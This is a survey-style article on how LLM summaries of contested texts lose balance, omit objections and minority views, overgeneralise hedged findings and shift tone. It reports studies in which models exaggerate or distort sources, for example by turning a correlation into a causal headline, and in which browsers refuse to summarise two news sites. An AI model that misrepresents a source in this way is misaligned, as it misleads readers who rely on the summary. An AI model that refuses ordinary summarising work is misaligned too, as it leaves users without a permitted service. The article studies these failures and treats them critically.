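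The gap nearly disappeared on subjects where models had no firm belief, including political and ideological ones. When given a plain request, every model was faithful to at least 87% of those documents. This suggests that a model is unlikely to misrepresent a book arguing for compulsory voting, and much more likely to misrepresent one arguing that a common vaccine is harmful. But the researchers used short, constructed documents, and a model might behave differently with a whole book that sets out its evidence.

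If an author makes a false health claim, a summary could report the claim accurately and add a separate disclaimer. This would warn readers while preserving what a critic would need to know to plan a rebuttal.

### What automatic scores miss

Checking summaries by hand is slow and expensive, so most published scores come from software. The oldest widely used measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Suppose the reference reads "The author argues that fines raise turnout." The sentence "The author denies that fines raise turnout" shares six of its seven words, while "Penalties bring more people to the polls, in this writer's view" shares one, so the false version scores far better than the accurate one. Liu and colleagues note that such measures match human judgments of LLM summaries less well, partly because they capture only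 surface overlap.

LLM judges can recognise a paraphrase, but they are better at approving faithful claims than at catching unfaithful ones. Kim and colleagues tested several judges on 723 claims about seven books, 69 of which readers had marked unfaithful. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a judge caught with the share of the claims it flagged that were errors, and has a maximum of 100. Given the whole book, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.5 on faithful claims but only 58.2 on unfaithful ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored 38.6 on unfaithful claims when given the whole book, and 24.9 when given only passages found by keyword search. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites another study with the same pattern. Newer judges should do better, and researchers have reused the FABLES books to test them. *VeriTrail* (2025), for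 instance, uses 22 of the 26.

Models used as judges also have biases. Min and colleagues found a systematic bias in how models rate their own summaries, and Liu and colleagues discarded each model's verdict on its own work for that reason. If the judge and the summarizing model both treat a claim in the book as false, the judge might also accept a summary that corrects it without saying so. This is an inference from the work of Zahraei and colleagues, who did not test it.

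Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. Min and colleagues measured agreement between their assessors on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.79 on whether a summary contained a given fact, but only 0.58 on whether its sentences were faithful, even though assessors saw LLM-written arguments for and against each sentence.

A judge that often misclassifies individual claims can still estimate the overall error rate well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a judge catches 30 of them but also flags 28 sound ones. Its F1 score is about 56, close to that of Claude 3 Opus in the FABLES test. Its estimated error rate is 5.8%, near the true 5%, yet almost half of the claims it flags are sound, and it misses 20 errors. Such a judge might be good enough to rank models, but a reader could not rely on it to identify the wrong sentences in a summary.

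## Which arguments and objections a summary keeps

Suppose a parliament debates compulsory voting. Supporters say it would raise turnout, make parties court poorer voters, and give winners a stronger mandate. Opponents reply that people have a right not to vote, that reluctant voters choose carelessly, and that fines fall hardest on the poor. A summary lists all three arguments in favour, then adds that one member worried about the cost to poor households. Every sentence in the summary is true, but a reader would conclude that the proposal met little resistance.

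The faithfulness score would not detect the problem, because it covers only the claims that a summary makes. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information "leaves no output span to inspect". Some checkers are designed to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a checker that a company uses on AI-written clinical notes. The instructions tell the model not to flag information that came up in the consultation but is missing from the note. That is reasonable for a tool meant to catch made-up information, but a note that left out a patient's allergy could pass.

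To find omissions, someone first has to decide what the summary should contain. Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, define coverage as the share of a reference list of a debate's main points that a set of summaries captures. This works for stock debates, such as whether to abandon school uniforms, but a contested book's author and critics might draw up different lists.

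Karkehabadi and colleagues tried another approach, altering one fact in the source and testing how strongly the summary depended on it. After they adjusted for the effect of rewording alone, the method could tell an omitted fact from an included one about 59% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Where researchers have counted both, summaries leave out far more facts than they get wrong. For *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) had eight models summarise 1,049 Canadian court opinions and 40 computer graphics papers in which experts had marked the parts of the argument. One LLM split the most important passages into single facts, and another labelled each fact as covered, missing or wrong in the summary. Depending on the model, the texts and which LLM did the labelling, 28% to 56% of the facts were missing and fewer than 6% were wrong.

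Some of that loss happens because summaries are short. On the graphics papers, summaries written by people scored 0.84 out of 1 for coverage, and the best model scored 0.80. The models were also small ones that anyone can download, and the larger ones generally left out less.

### Drawing a debate as a graph

Counting the facts a summary omits does not show whether the omissions favour one side. A summary that drops two arguments for a proposal and two against it may be incomplete but fair, while one that drops four arguments against it is not fair. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) measures this by turning the debate and its summary into argument graphs and comparing them.

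Each proposal and each argument is a node in the graph. A link from one node to another means the first supports or attacks the second. Every node has a strength between 0 and 1. Proposals start at 0.5, and in the researchers' examples every argument starts at 0.2. Support then moves a node's strength towards 1, and attacks move it towards 0.

The first of the calculation's two steps combines the strengths of the supporting arguments into one number and those of the attacking arguments into another. Two arguments with strengths *a* and *b* combine to *a* + *b* − *ab*, so two arguments at 0.2 make 0.36, and a third at 0.2 brings the total to 0.488. Each extra argument of the same strength adds less than the one before, and the total never passes 1.

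The second step compares the two numbers. If support is greater, the proposal's strength rises by the difference multiplied by the distance from its starting value to 1. If attack is greater, its strength falls by the difference multiplied by the starting value.

In the debate on compulsory voting, the three supporting arguments have a combined strength of 0.488, and so do the three attacking arguments, so the proposal's strength stays at 0.50. The summary dropped two of the attacking arguments, which reduced the combined attack to 0.2 and raised the proposal's strength to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.2) = 0.644. A shorter summary that kept one argument on each side would have left the proposal's strength at 0.50.

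Arguments can also attack or support one another, so the graph can represent a reply to an objection. If a book makes a proposal with a strength of 0.5 and discusses one objection with a strength of 0.2, the objection alone would lower the proposal's strength to 0.40. If the author answers the objection, the reply cuts the objection's strength to 0.16, which raises the proposal's to 0.42. A summary that keeps the objection but drops the reply therefore makes the author's case look weaker than it is in the book.

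The numbers don't measure whether an argument is good. Every argument starts at 0.2, so a careful study and a passing remark count equally. The method allows different starting values, such as ones based on how often speakers made a point, but Cunningham and colleagues left that for later work.

### The European Parliament test

They tried the method on European Parliament debates from 2006 to 2008, in which members discuss the numbered provisions of a resolution before voting on it. They report results for two debates. They prompted two of Anthropic's models, the smaller Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Sonnet, to write a "comprehensive summary" in full paragraphs. The prompt did not mention balance.

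One measure was the share of provisions whose strength stayed on the same side of 0.5, so that a provision with net support in the debate kept it in the summary. Another was the share whose strength changed by no more than 0.1.

| Debate and model | Same side of 0.5 | Within 0.1 of the debate |
|---|---|---|
| First debate, Sonnet | 26% | 52% |
| First debate, Haiku | 19% | 30% |
| Second debate, Sonnet | 53% | 40% |
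| Second debate, Haiku | 47% | 0% |

The summaries preserved the balance for only 19% to 53% of the provisions. Both summaries of the second debate scored 0.84 on BERTScore, an established measure of how similar two texts are in meaning.

The second debate was about the EU's internal market and globalisation. Provision 15 called for the Better Regulation programme to continue. The provision's strength was 0.47 in the debate, which indicates slight net opposition, but 0.89 in Haiku's summary and 0.54 in Sonnet's. The software linked three sentences in Haiku's summary to the provision as support and one as an attack, Kyriacos Triantaphyllides's criticism that the report favoured large companies. In Sonnet's summary, it linked five sentences as support and six as attacks, including Godfrey Bloom's complaint that politicians nearly always waste the money they spend.

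Haiku's summary had three supporters and one attacker, as did the compulsory voting example, which scored 0.644. Haiku's summary scored higher because other sentences strengthened its supporters. One of those supporters was the model's own remark about what "the consensus seemed to be".

The links are debatable, though. Bloom was attacking state aid, which is not obviously an attack on better regulation. Haiku's supporting sentences include the claim that isolation is not an option for Europe, which many opponents of the provision could have accepted.

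Cunningham and colleagues used an LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, to draw these links, and chose it for cost reasons. It matched the human labels on 68% of the argument pairs in a test set. People found the task hard too. Three coders who knew EU politics agreed on 76.6% of pairs, and their agreement beyond chance ranged from fair to moderate across topics.

The formula may also exaggerate the gap between a long debate and a short summary. Because each extra argument adds less, a proposal with many arguments on both sides ends up near 0.5 whichever side has more. With 40 supporters and 20 attackers, each with a strength of 0.2, a proposal's strength is 0.506. A summary that kept four supporters and two attackers would preserve the two-to-one ratio, but the proposal's strength would be 0.615, so the summary would fail the 0.1 test. One or two mislabelled links can also move a proposal this close to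 0.5 across the midpoint.

An argument in the debate graph can support or attack only earlier arguments, whereas any sentence in the summary graph can support any other, including in a loop. This difference could raise the strengths in the summaries even if nothing important were missing.

These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but the direction of the shift is harder to dismiss. Of the seven provisions from the second debate whose strengths the researchers list, four had a strength of 0.50 in the debate and 0.90 in Haiku's summary. The share of arguments in favour, which the formula does not affect, also rose in Haiku's summary. On average, 50% of the arguments bearing on a provision in the second debate were in favour, compared with 65% in Haiku's summary and only 52% in the summary by Sonnet, the larger model.

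### Endings and conclusions

Whether a summary keeps a passage may depend on where the passage comes in the text. *Attention Flows* compares Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, some written from the full text and others from only the title and author. An LLM matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described, which showed how much of each summary covered each part of the novel.

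Human summaries covered the novels fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards the second half. Summaries from all the models except Llama 4 Scout and GLM 4 leaned further that way, and some, including GPT 5.4's, devoted a marked share of their sentences to the very end. The difference in the average was small. On a scale from 0 at the start of a novel to 1 at the end, the average position was 0.54 for the human summaries and 0.57 for those by GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

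Giving models the full text strengthened the lean. Summaries written from the title alone had an average position of 0.53, close to the human figure, while those written from the full text averaged 0.57. Larger models also tended to lean more. But the full text also cut the share of chapters that the summaries skipped from 42% to 27%. People skipped 22%, and GPT 5.4 skipped 17%.

One possible cause is a weakness known as "lost in the middle", in which models make less use of material far from either end of a long input. The researchers looked inside one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as it summarised four of the novels. In 63% of cases, the chapter it gave most weight to was one that the summary sentence described. For *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, this was true in only 25% to 33% of cases.

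Many polemics state their thesis in an early chapter, deal with exceptions and weak evidence in the middle, and end with a call for action. If models give the endings of such books extra space, as they do with novels, a summary would report the call for action in full and say less about the conditions attached to it. An author who saves the replies to critics for the last chapter might benefit. This is only an inference, because the end of a novel resolves the plot and deserves extra space in a way that the end of a polemic may not.

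The court opinions are more relevant evidence because they consist largely of argument. Elaraby and Litman found that the models drew mostly on the beginnings and ends of the opinions, while the human summaries showed no such pattern. The models also covered the judges' conclusions better than the legal questions or the reasons for the decisions, even when the researchers compared passages of similar length and position. In the graphics papers, the models were worst at covering claims about earlier research and established knowledge.

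If a summary of a contested book followed the same pattern, it would report the author's conclusions but give less of the reasoning and less of what other researchers had found. A reader who doesn't see the reasoning can dispute little besides the conclusions.

### Minority views in public consultations

A book's critics are often a minority of the people whose views it presents, and no study seems to have measured how well AI summaries of contested books represent them. The closest evidence comes from governments and researchers who use LLMs to summarize the opinions of hundreds or thousands of people.

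Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI was changing their lives. They asked each person whether their view differed from most Americans' views. Eighteen models then summarised the opinions, and a smaller model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

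All 18 models represented the self-described minority less well. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers split the opinions at random instead, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002. For scale, the overall scores of the best and worst models in the study's main comparison differed by 0.07.

People who feel outnumbered don't always say something unusual. Many of the self-described minority were unsure, like the person who wanted more data before judging tariffs. So Zhu and colleagues also used software to pick out opinions with rare content, such as the claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Fewer than a tenth of the opinions fell into both groups. The unusual opinions also scored lower with most models, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI.

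Some of this is fair, because a short summary that gives views space in proportion to their support will represent a rare opinion less fully than a common one. The scoring model is also a rough guide. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, although the general-purpose LLMs the researchers tried did much worse.

In 2025 the Canadian government consulted the public on its AI strategy and used LLMs to analyse the answers. According to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the industry department said that some of the AI output went into its summary report "paraphrased or taken directly", and that human reviewers had validated and refined the analyses. Any faults in the report could therefore come from the models, the officials or both.

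Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared the official summaries on education and on trust with 5,253 responses. Software converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar each response was to the summary. Responses below a similarity threshold counted as excluded. By that measure, the summaries excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust.

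Those totals depend heavily on the threshold. Moving it changed the figure for education from 1.6% to 31.8%. The threshold was also tied to the spread of the scores, so some responses would probably fall below it however good the summary was. The differences between groups are more informative, because the groups ranked in the same order at every threshold Mahajan tried. The exclusion rate was 88.1% among people who distrusted oversight of AI, 78.6% among those critical of educational technology, and 1.7% in a large group closer to mainstream policy.

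Style explains some of the pattern. Short responses and those unlike others in their own group scored lower, while responses in confident, directive language scored slightly higher. People excluded on one topic were more likely to be excluded on the other.

The first version of the paper makes some claims that are too strong. Mahajan calls the summaries "inconsistent with good-faith compression", partly because the one on education contained only 13.2% of the key phrases that participants used. But that summary was six sentences long, which is too short to include most of the more than 2,000 key phrases.

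The first version also reported that the official summaries covered people's views less well than a random baseline. Mahajan reversed this finding in a later version, where the summaries had higher coverage on average than random text of exactly the same length. Whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the software used to compare meanings. Low coverage was still concentrated among responses that were critical of educational technology or distrustful of technology and oversight.

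Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, compared the government's summary with its expert submissions and noticed similar gaps. Geist writes that some experts thought government grants had become counterproductive because they shielded firms from market discipline. The summary did not address that argument. The experts also disagreed about how to regulate AI, though nearly all thought public trust was essential.

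### Where coverage was good

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) found much better results on a narrower task. It tested Consult, a British government tool that suggests themes for the answers to a consultation. Officials approve or edit the list of themes, and an LLM assigns each answer to one or more of them. The test used a consultation about health and disability benefits, with 125 people reviewing 87,738 answers.

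Reviewers left Consult's choice of themes unchanged for 73% of answers. Consult's choices matched a reviewer's more closely (0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement) than two reviewers' choices matched each other (0.710). Reviewers changed the themes about as often for people with a health condition or disability (27.0%) as for people without one (27.6%). Reviewers found that 4.5% of answers contained a point missing from the list of themes.

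The comparison between reviewers makes Consult look better than it should, because reviewers edited its suggestions instead of starting from scratch. Two people who each made a few different changes would both agree with Consult more than with each other. Reviewers also added almost three times as many themes as they removed, which suggests that Consult more often misses themes than adds wrong ones. When the evaluators, who also built Consult, checked whether the ranking of themes had changed, they left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, where minority views are most likely to be found.

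Consult counts themes and lets officials read the original answers, but it does not write a prose summary, the step that caused trouble in Canada. A person or another model still has to select which themes to mention and in what order.

Other researchers avoid rewriting altogether. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) examines rules for choosing a few of the participants' own statements to represent the rest. If seven statements are to be chosen, two very popular ones might be enough to satisfy a weaker rule, leaving the choice of the other five unconstrained. A stricter rule requires each statement to represent about the same number of people, so with 700 participants, each of the seven would represent about 100.

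Mahajan's later version also supports using people's own words. Sentences selected from the Canadian responses covered the remaining responses better than the official summaries of the same length did, including the responses that had been covered least well. But choosing statements in proportion to their support can still leave out a minority view, such as one held by 20 people when seven statements must represent 700.

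## How qualifications and uncertainty get lost

A summary can mention every argument in a book and still drop the words that qualify them, such as "probably" or "in the three countries studied". Those words are easy to cut because the sentence reads just as well without them.

Researchers call it overgeneralisation when a summary states a conclusion more broadly than its source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three forms of it. A sentence from the invented book on compulsory voting can illustrate all three: "In the three countries, 62% of non-voters who received a fine voted at the next election."

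A summary might turn the figure into a general statement: "Non-voters who received a fine voted at the next election." It might also put the claim in the present tense, making a result from three countries sound like a rule: "Non-voters who receive a fine vote at the next election." Or it might turn the result into a recommendation: "Governments should fine non-voters." The author may well believe that, but the original sentence didn't recommend anything.

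In linguistics, a generic is a statement about a whole category that doesn't specify a quantity. "Children like sweets" is a generic that could mean some, most or all children. Peters and Chin-Yee counted generics only in the present tense, so the loss of a quantity and the change of tense often came together.

In one example, a trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the weekly dose or the 26-week period.

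### What 4,900 summaries showed

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Another 600 were of full medical articles. Two people marked each original and each summary as broad if it contained at least one general, present-tense or action-guiding conclusion.

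The table gives results for the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. Each figure is the share of summaries with a broad conclusion minus that 20%.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
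| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

Claude 2, an older model, came out at −1%, and none of the Claude models differed significantly from the originals. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that six of the ten models systematically exaggerated. The six include ChatGPT-4.5, at 21%, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was only one percentage point lower. ChatGPT-4.5 also missed the stricter significance threshold that Peters and Chin-Yee set for this comparison (p = 0.047 against a limit of 0.025).

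Models sometimes narrowed a claim instead, though less often. Given a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo broadened the conclusions of 41 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed those of 8. Claude 2 broadened 10 and narrowed 13.

Asking models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Every model given this prompt did worse except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this resembles how people think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test the idea. They also tried only one such wording, so asking models to keep the numbers and the past tense might still help.

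Lowering the temperature setting makes the wording less random, and the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Many chat apps do not let users change this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of full articles with human ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarize new medical research for other doctors. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by the GPT-4 models and DeepSeek as in the human ones. Because this figure compares odds, broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common. If 30% of the human summaries had contained one, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would have, a little more than double. The comparison included no Claude model, and Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have more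 reason to hype research than *Journal Watch* does.

Newer models in the study tended to broaden claims more than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may be one reason. If raters prefer answers that sound confident and apply widely, a model that keeps every qualification may score lower. Scientists also overgeneralise in their own papers, so models could have learned to do the same from their training text.

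### Whether a broader claim misleads

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts the figures but questions whether they show a problem. An abstract is among the most cautious parts of a paper. In the discussion section, scientists routinely go further, relating their results to other work and suggesting what they might mean, and readers want some of that interpretation from a summary. A summary could therefore say what the scientists would say, or what most readers would reasonably infer, and still count as an overgeneralisation because the abstract used the past tense. In Grawitch's view, the study measures how closely models stick to a text and cannot distinguish exaggeration from ordinary inference.

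Peters and Chin-Yee had conceded part of this in the paper. They write that general statements are often justified and useful, and that they did not assess whether the evidence supported any of them. They judged the summaries against the source text. They argue that if a user asks only for a summary of a text, any change in the scope of its claims is a fault, even if the broader claim is true.

A later experiment tested how wording affects readers. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, each written as a general statement ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The participants, along with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale. The general versions scored about a third of a point higher than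 the others.

The wording has a modest effect, which is larger for some readers than for others. Psychologists lowered their ratings for the past tense by about half a point more than laypeople did. Laypeople also took general statements to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. A scientist might write "statins reduce the risk" and expect readers to infer the limits, but many won't.

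Grawitch's objection is strongest where nobody disputes the scope of a finding. Little is lost if a summary says that aspirin relieves headaches without saying how many patients were in the trial. When a work is contested, people often disagree about the scope itself. Critics of the book on compulsory voting may agree that fines raised turnout in the three countries but deny that they would do so elsewhere. Someone who reads only that "fines raise turnout" gets the author's side of that dispute without learning that the claim is disputed.

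### Newer models

All ten models in the 2025 study are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the full study on 2026 models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's own article as the text, and the same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear. As Grawitch says, one article is not enough evidence to draw a conclusion.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measures how models change the certainty of scientific and medical texts when they rewrite them. Most of the models tended to make the texts sound more certain. In one case, the small model Qwen3 8B turned a radiologist's tentative impression into a definite finding. Most of the change in scientific texts came in the first rewrite, but in medical texts it could build up over repeated rewrites. That would be a concern for long books if the same happens there, because software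 that summarizes a book in chunks and then merges the summaries also rewrites the text several times.

People are not a high bar here. Earlier research, which the paper cites, found that media accounts inflate around 30% of scientific findings.

Summaries may drop informal hedges more often than formal ones. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese YouTube videos on medical topics. The summaries lost many of the speakers' conversational hedges, and a slight increase in formal expressions of uncertainty did not make up for the loss. An author who expresses doubt conversationally, as many popular writers do, might therefore sound surer in a summary than one who writes like an academic.

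Peters and colleagues asked people and AI models how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among the people, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% chose a general statement with no qualification, which ChatGPT-5 chose 52% of the time. One of ChatGPT-5's answers included a warning that hedging could "dilute the message". DeepSeek's choices mostly matched those of the people. But the question was about preferred wording, and a model that chooses a bold sentence in a survey may still copy a cautious one when given the source text.

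Evidence from a different task is more encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports on models that answered questions about research into microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no inventions or distortions in 75 answers each, while two smaller models produced two and seven. However, all four left things out, with between 64 and 68 omissions each. Specific questions about a paper's evidence also direct a model to the limits of that evidence, which "summarise this" does not.

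Models can also err by making everything sound equally uncertain. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 simulated probability estimates for events such as a flood. Each model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. The two are separate, since a forecaster can be very sure that a flood is unlikely.

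GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, or 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates. Like the other models, it kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whether the estimates were tightly bunched or widely scattered. Supplying the relevant statistics, already calculated, did not help, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words. The models were not summarising text, but if they chose words the same way in a summary, they would describe a book's best-supported finding and its most speculative guess in similar terms.

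### The *Science* press office test

The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science* and several related journals, has a team called SciPak that writes short summaries of forthcoming papers for reporters. In December 2023 the team decided to test whether ChatGPT Plus could do the same job.

Abigail Eisenstadt, who led SciPak's test of ChatGPT summaries, described it in the Grammar Girl podcast episode *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. For about a year, the team picked up to two papers a week that it had already covered, around 64 in all. ChatGPT summarised each paper using three prompts, ranging from a general request to an outline of SciPak's own format. The writer who had covered the paper then scored the summaries from one to five on whether they were compelling and whether they could pass as SciPak's work. The average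 scores all fell between two and three.

ChatGPT called so much research "groundbreaking" that Science's press team eventually changed the prompt to tell it to stop. Eisenstadt describes a worse error in an interview with The Last Word on Nothing, *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (2025). A study had found a correlation between higher childhood body mass index and schizophrenia risk, but ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds." Eisenstadt doubted that an editor who hadn't read the paper would catch the mistake.

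In *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* (Eisenstadt, 2025), the team concluded that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards". The judges knew which summary was ChatGPT's, were comparing it with their own work, and had some reason to hope it would do worse. Eisenstadt defends using these judges because only someone who knew the paper would notice that a summary had failed to mention, say, that the subjects were mice. The team also kept its prompts simple and used no reasoning models, which write working notes before they answer, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

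ChatGPT did better on review articles and commentaries. Eisenstadt's explanation is that their authors have already interpreted the research, so the model only has to restate it. In popular nonfiction, too, the author has usually spelled out what the research is supposed to mean. Models may therefore summarise a polemic better than the studies it cites, but they would also repeat the author's exaggerations.

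### Checks for certainty

The simplest check is to count the hedges in the source and the summary, as the study of Japanese videos did. But this doesn't detect when a summary applies a claim more broadly than the source did. For example, "Fines may raise turnout" keeps the hedge but omits that the finding came from three countries. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the broadened claims in their sample often contained words like "may" or "suggests".

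Their method of marking tense, quantity and recommendations catches summaries that drop the limits on a claim's scope, but it can miss other changes. For example, it would treat "Childhood obesity is linked to schizophrenia" and "Childhood obesity causes schizophrenia" alike, because both are general statements in the present tense.

An LLM judge can look for more kinds of change at once. For Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, an LLM wrote 30 questions about whether a summary is faithful to its source. Six of them deal with certainty, and between them they cover these faults:

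- presenting a tentative or conditional claim as definite
- adding words such as "proves" or "exactly" that the source's own certainty does not support
- changing a likelihood, for example from "possible" to "likely"
- leaving out hedges such as "may" or "appears to"
- crediting a broad consensus with a claim that the source attributes to one person or study
- turning a hypothesis or an early finding into an established fact

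A further question, listed under misrepresentation, asks about missing conditions and exceptions that would change how a reader understands the claim.

The judge scores each question from 1 to 10, and software averages the scores within each group. A small program trained on human verdicts then uses the averages to decide whether the summary is faithful. On news summaries in eight languages, the best-performing setup in the main comparison averaged 74.9% accuracy, with faithful and unfaithful summaries weighted equally. The same model averaged 70.1% when it gave a verdict directly. Both figures are for faithfulness as a whole and do not measure how often the six questions catch an overstatement.

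### The author's confidence and the strength of the evidence

These checks show only whether a summary matches the author's confidence, which may be higher or lower than the evidence warrants.

Suppose the voting book's author declares that compulsory voting "will end child poverty within ten years". The only evidence is one country where child poverty fell after the fines began. One summary reads, "The author is certain that compulsory voting will end child poverty within ten years." This reports the author's confidence correctly but leaves out how little evidence supports the claim.

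A book might state with certainty that compulsory voting will end child poverty within ten years, using evidence from only one country. A summary that reads, "The author suggests that compulsory voting may help to reduce child poverty," is closer to what the evidence allows, but it misstates the book. Readers would think the author was cautious, and might think critics of the ten-year promise were being unfair. A summary could instead report both the claim and its evidence: "The author is certain that compulsory voting will end child poverty within ten years, but the evidence in the book comes from one country." Deciding whether a summary should correct an overconfident author in this way involves fairness as well as calibration.

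A summary can also misrepresent its source while stating something true. If a doctor wrote in 1950 that smoking "may" cause lung cancer, the summary "The author shows that smoking causes lung cancer" would overstate the doctor's claim, even though smoking does cause lung cancer.

Peters and Chin-Yee count a summary as overgeneralized only if its conclusions are broader than those in the source. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a broad conclusion. A model that repeated all 88 conclusions unchanged would have a perfect record, whether or not the studies justified them. Most polemics are full of sweeping claims in the present tense, so a summary could hardly broaden them further by this measure. A low overgeneralization score for such a book would show only that the summary's claims were no broader than the book's.

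An author's confidence can be hard to determine because it may vary from one part of a text to another. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* examines whether papers express their results with different certainty in the abstract than in the discussion and conclusion, since a model that had read only abstracts would learn only the abstract's version. A book's author may likewise promise in the introduction to prove a claim, then argue in chapter 6 only that it is plausible. Elaraby and Litman found that models drew mostly on the beginnings and ends of court opinions. If models treat books the same way, their summaries will tend to repeat the promise and leave out the more modest claim.

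## How summaries change tone and political slant

Two newspapers cover the same vote. One reports that parliament passed fines for non-voters, and the other reports that parliament rammed them through, which makes the vote sound illegitimate. Framing is the choice of words and emphasis that makes the same facts favour one reading. When it favours one political side, researchers call it slant. An LLM rewords an author's case when it summarises it, so the summary can change the slant and emotional tone even if it keeps every argument and hedge.

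### The browser audit

The most detailed evidence comes from the audit of browser summaries by Xia and colleagues. They took political articles that 15 US outlets published between January 2024 and June 2025. The outlets, which include *The New York Times*, Reuters and Fox News, are split evenly between left-leaning, near the centre and right-leaning. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Chrome, Edge and Comet and used the browser's summary feature. This produced 41,331 usable summaries of 13,777 articles. The browsers consistently refused to summarise Breitbart and ZeroHedge, so the researchers dropped both sites.

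On average, the source article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor ruled out 14.7%. Edge's summaries had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3%, and Chrome's had the lowest, at 76.6%. Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics. A close reading of 880 sentences from 90 summaries found 51 attribution errors. Only nine sentences contained a made-up claim, but each was in a different summary, so one in ten of the summaries was affected.

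The researchers measured slant by having GPT-5.2 rate every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. They told it to judge the author's framing, tone and evaluative language, and to ignore views the author merely quotes or describes. GPT-5.2 also rated each text's stance toward each party as negative, neutral or positive, and its anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong. A smaller model, trained on millions of news posts, classified each text as negative or not.

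The table shows how many articles and summaries had each property, worked out from the counts in the paper.

| | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans left | 21% | 16% | 17% | 19% |
| Leans right | 18% | 9% | 15% | 18% |
| Negative | 49% | 35% | 35% | 38% |
| Expresses anger | 60% | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| Expresses fear | 78% | 65% | 72% | 72% |

The pattern is similar for individual articles. Averaged across the browsers, 56.1% of angry articles got a less angry summary, while 2.3% of articles without anger got an angry one. For negativity, the figures were 34.8% and 8.8%. About 31% of slanted articles got a less slanted summary, and about 5% of neutral articles got a slanted one.

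The summaries were calmer overall, but about seven in ten slanted articles kept their slant when summarized. Comet toned down 19% of right-leaning articles, but the total share that leaned right did not fall. This is because its summaries of some other articles leaned right when the originals had not.

### Which side gets the calmer summary

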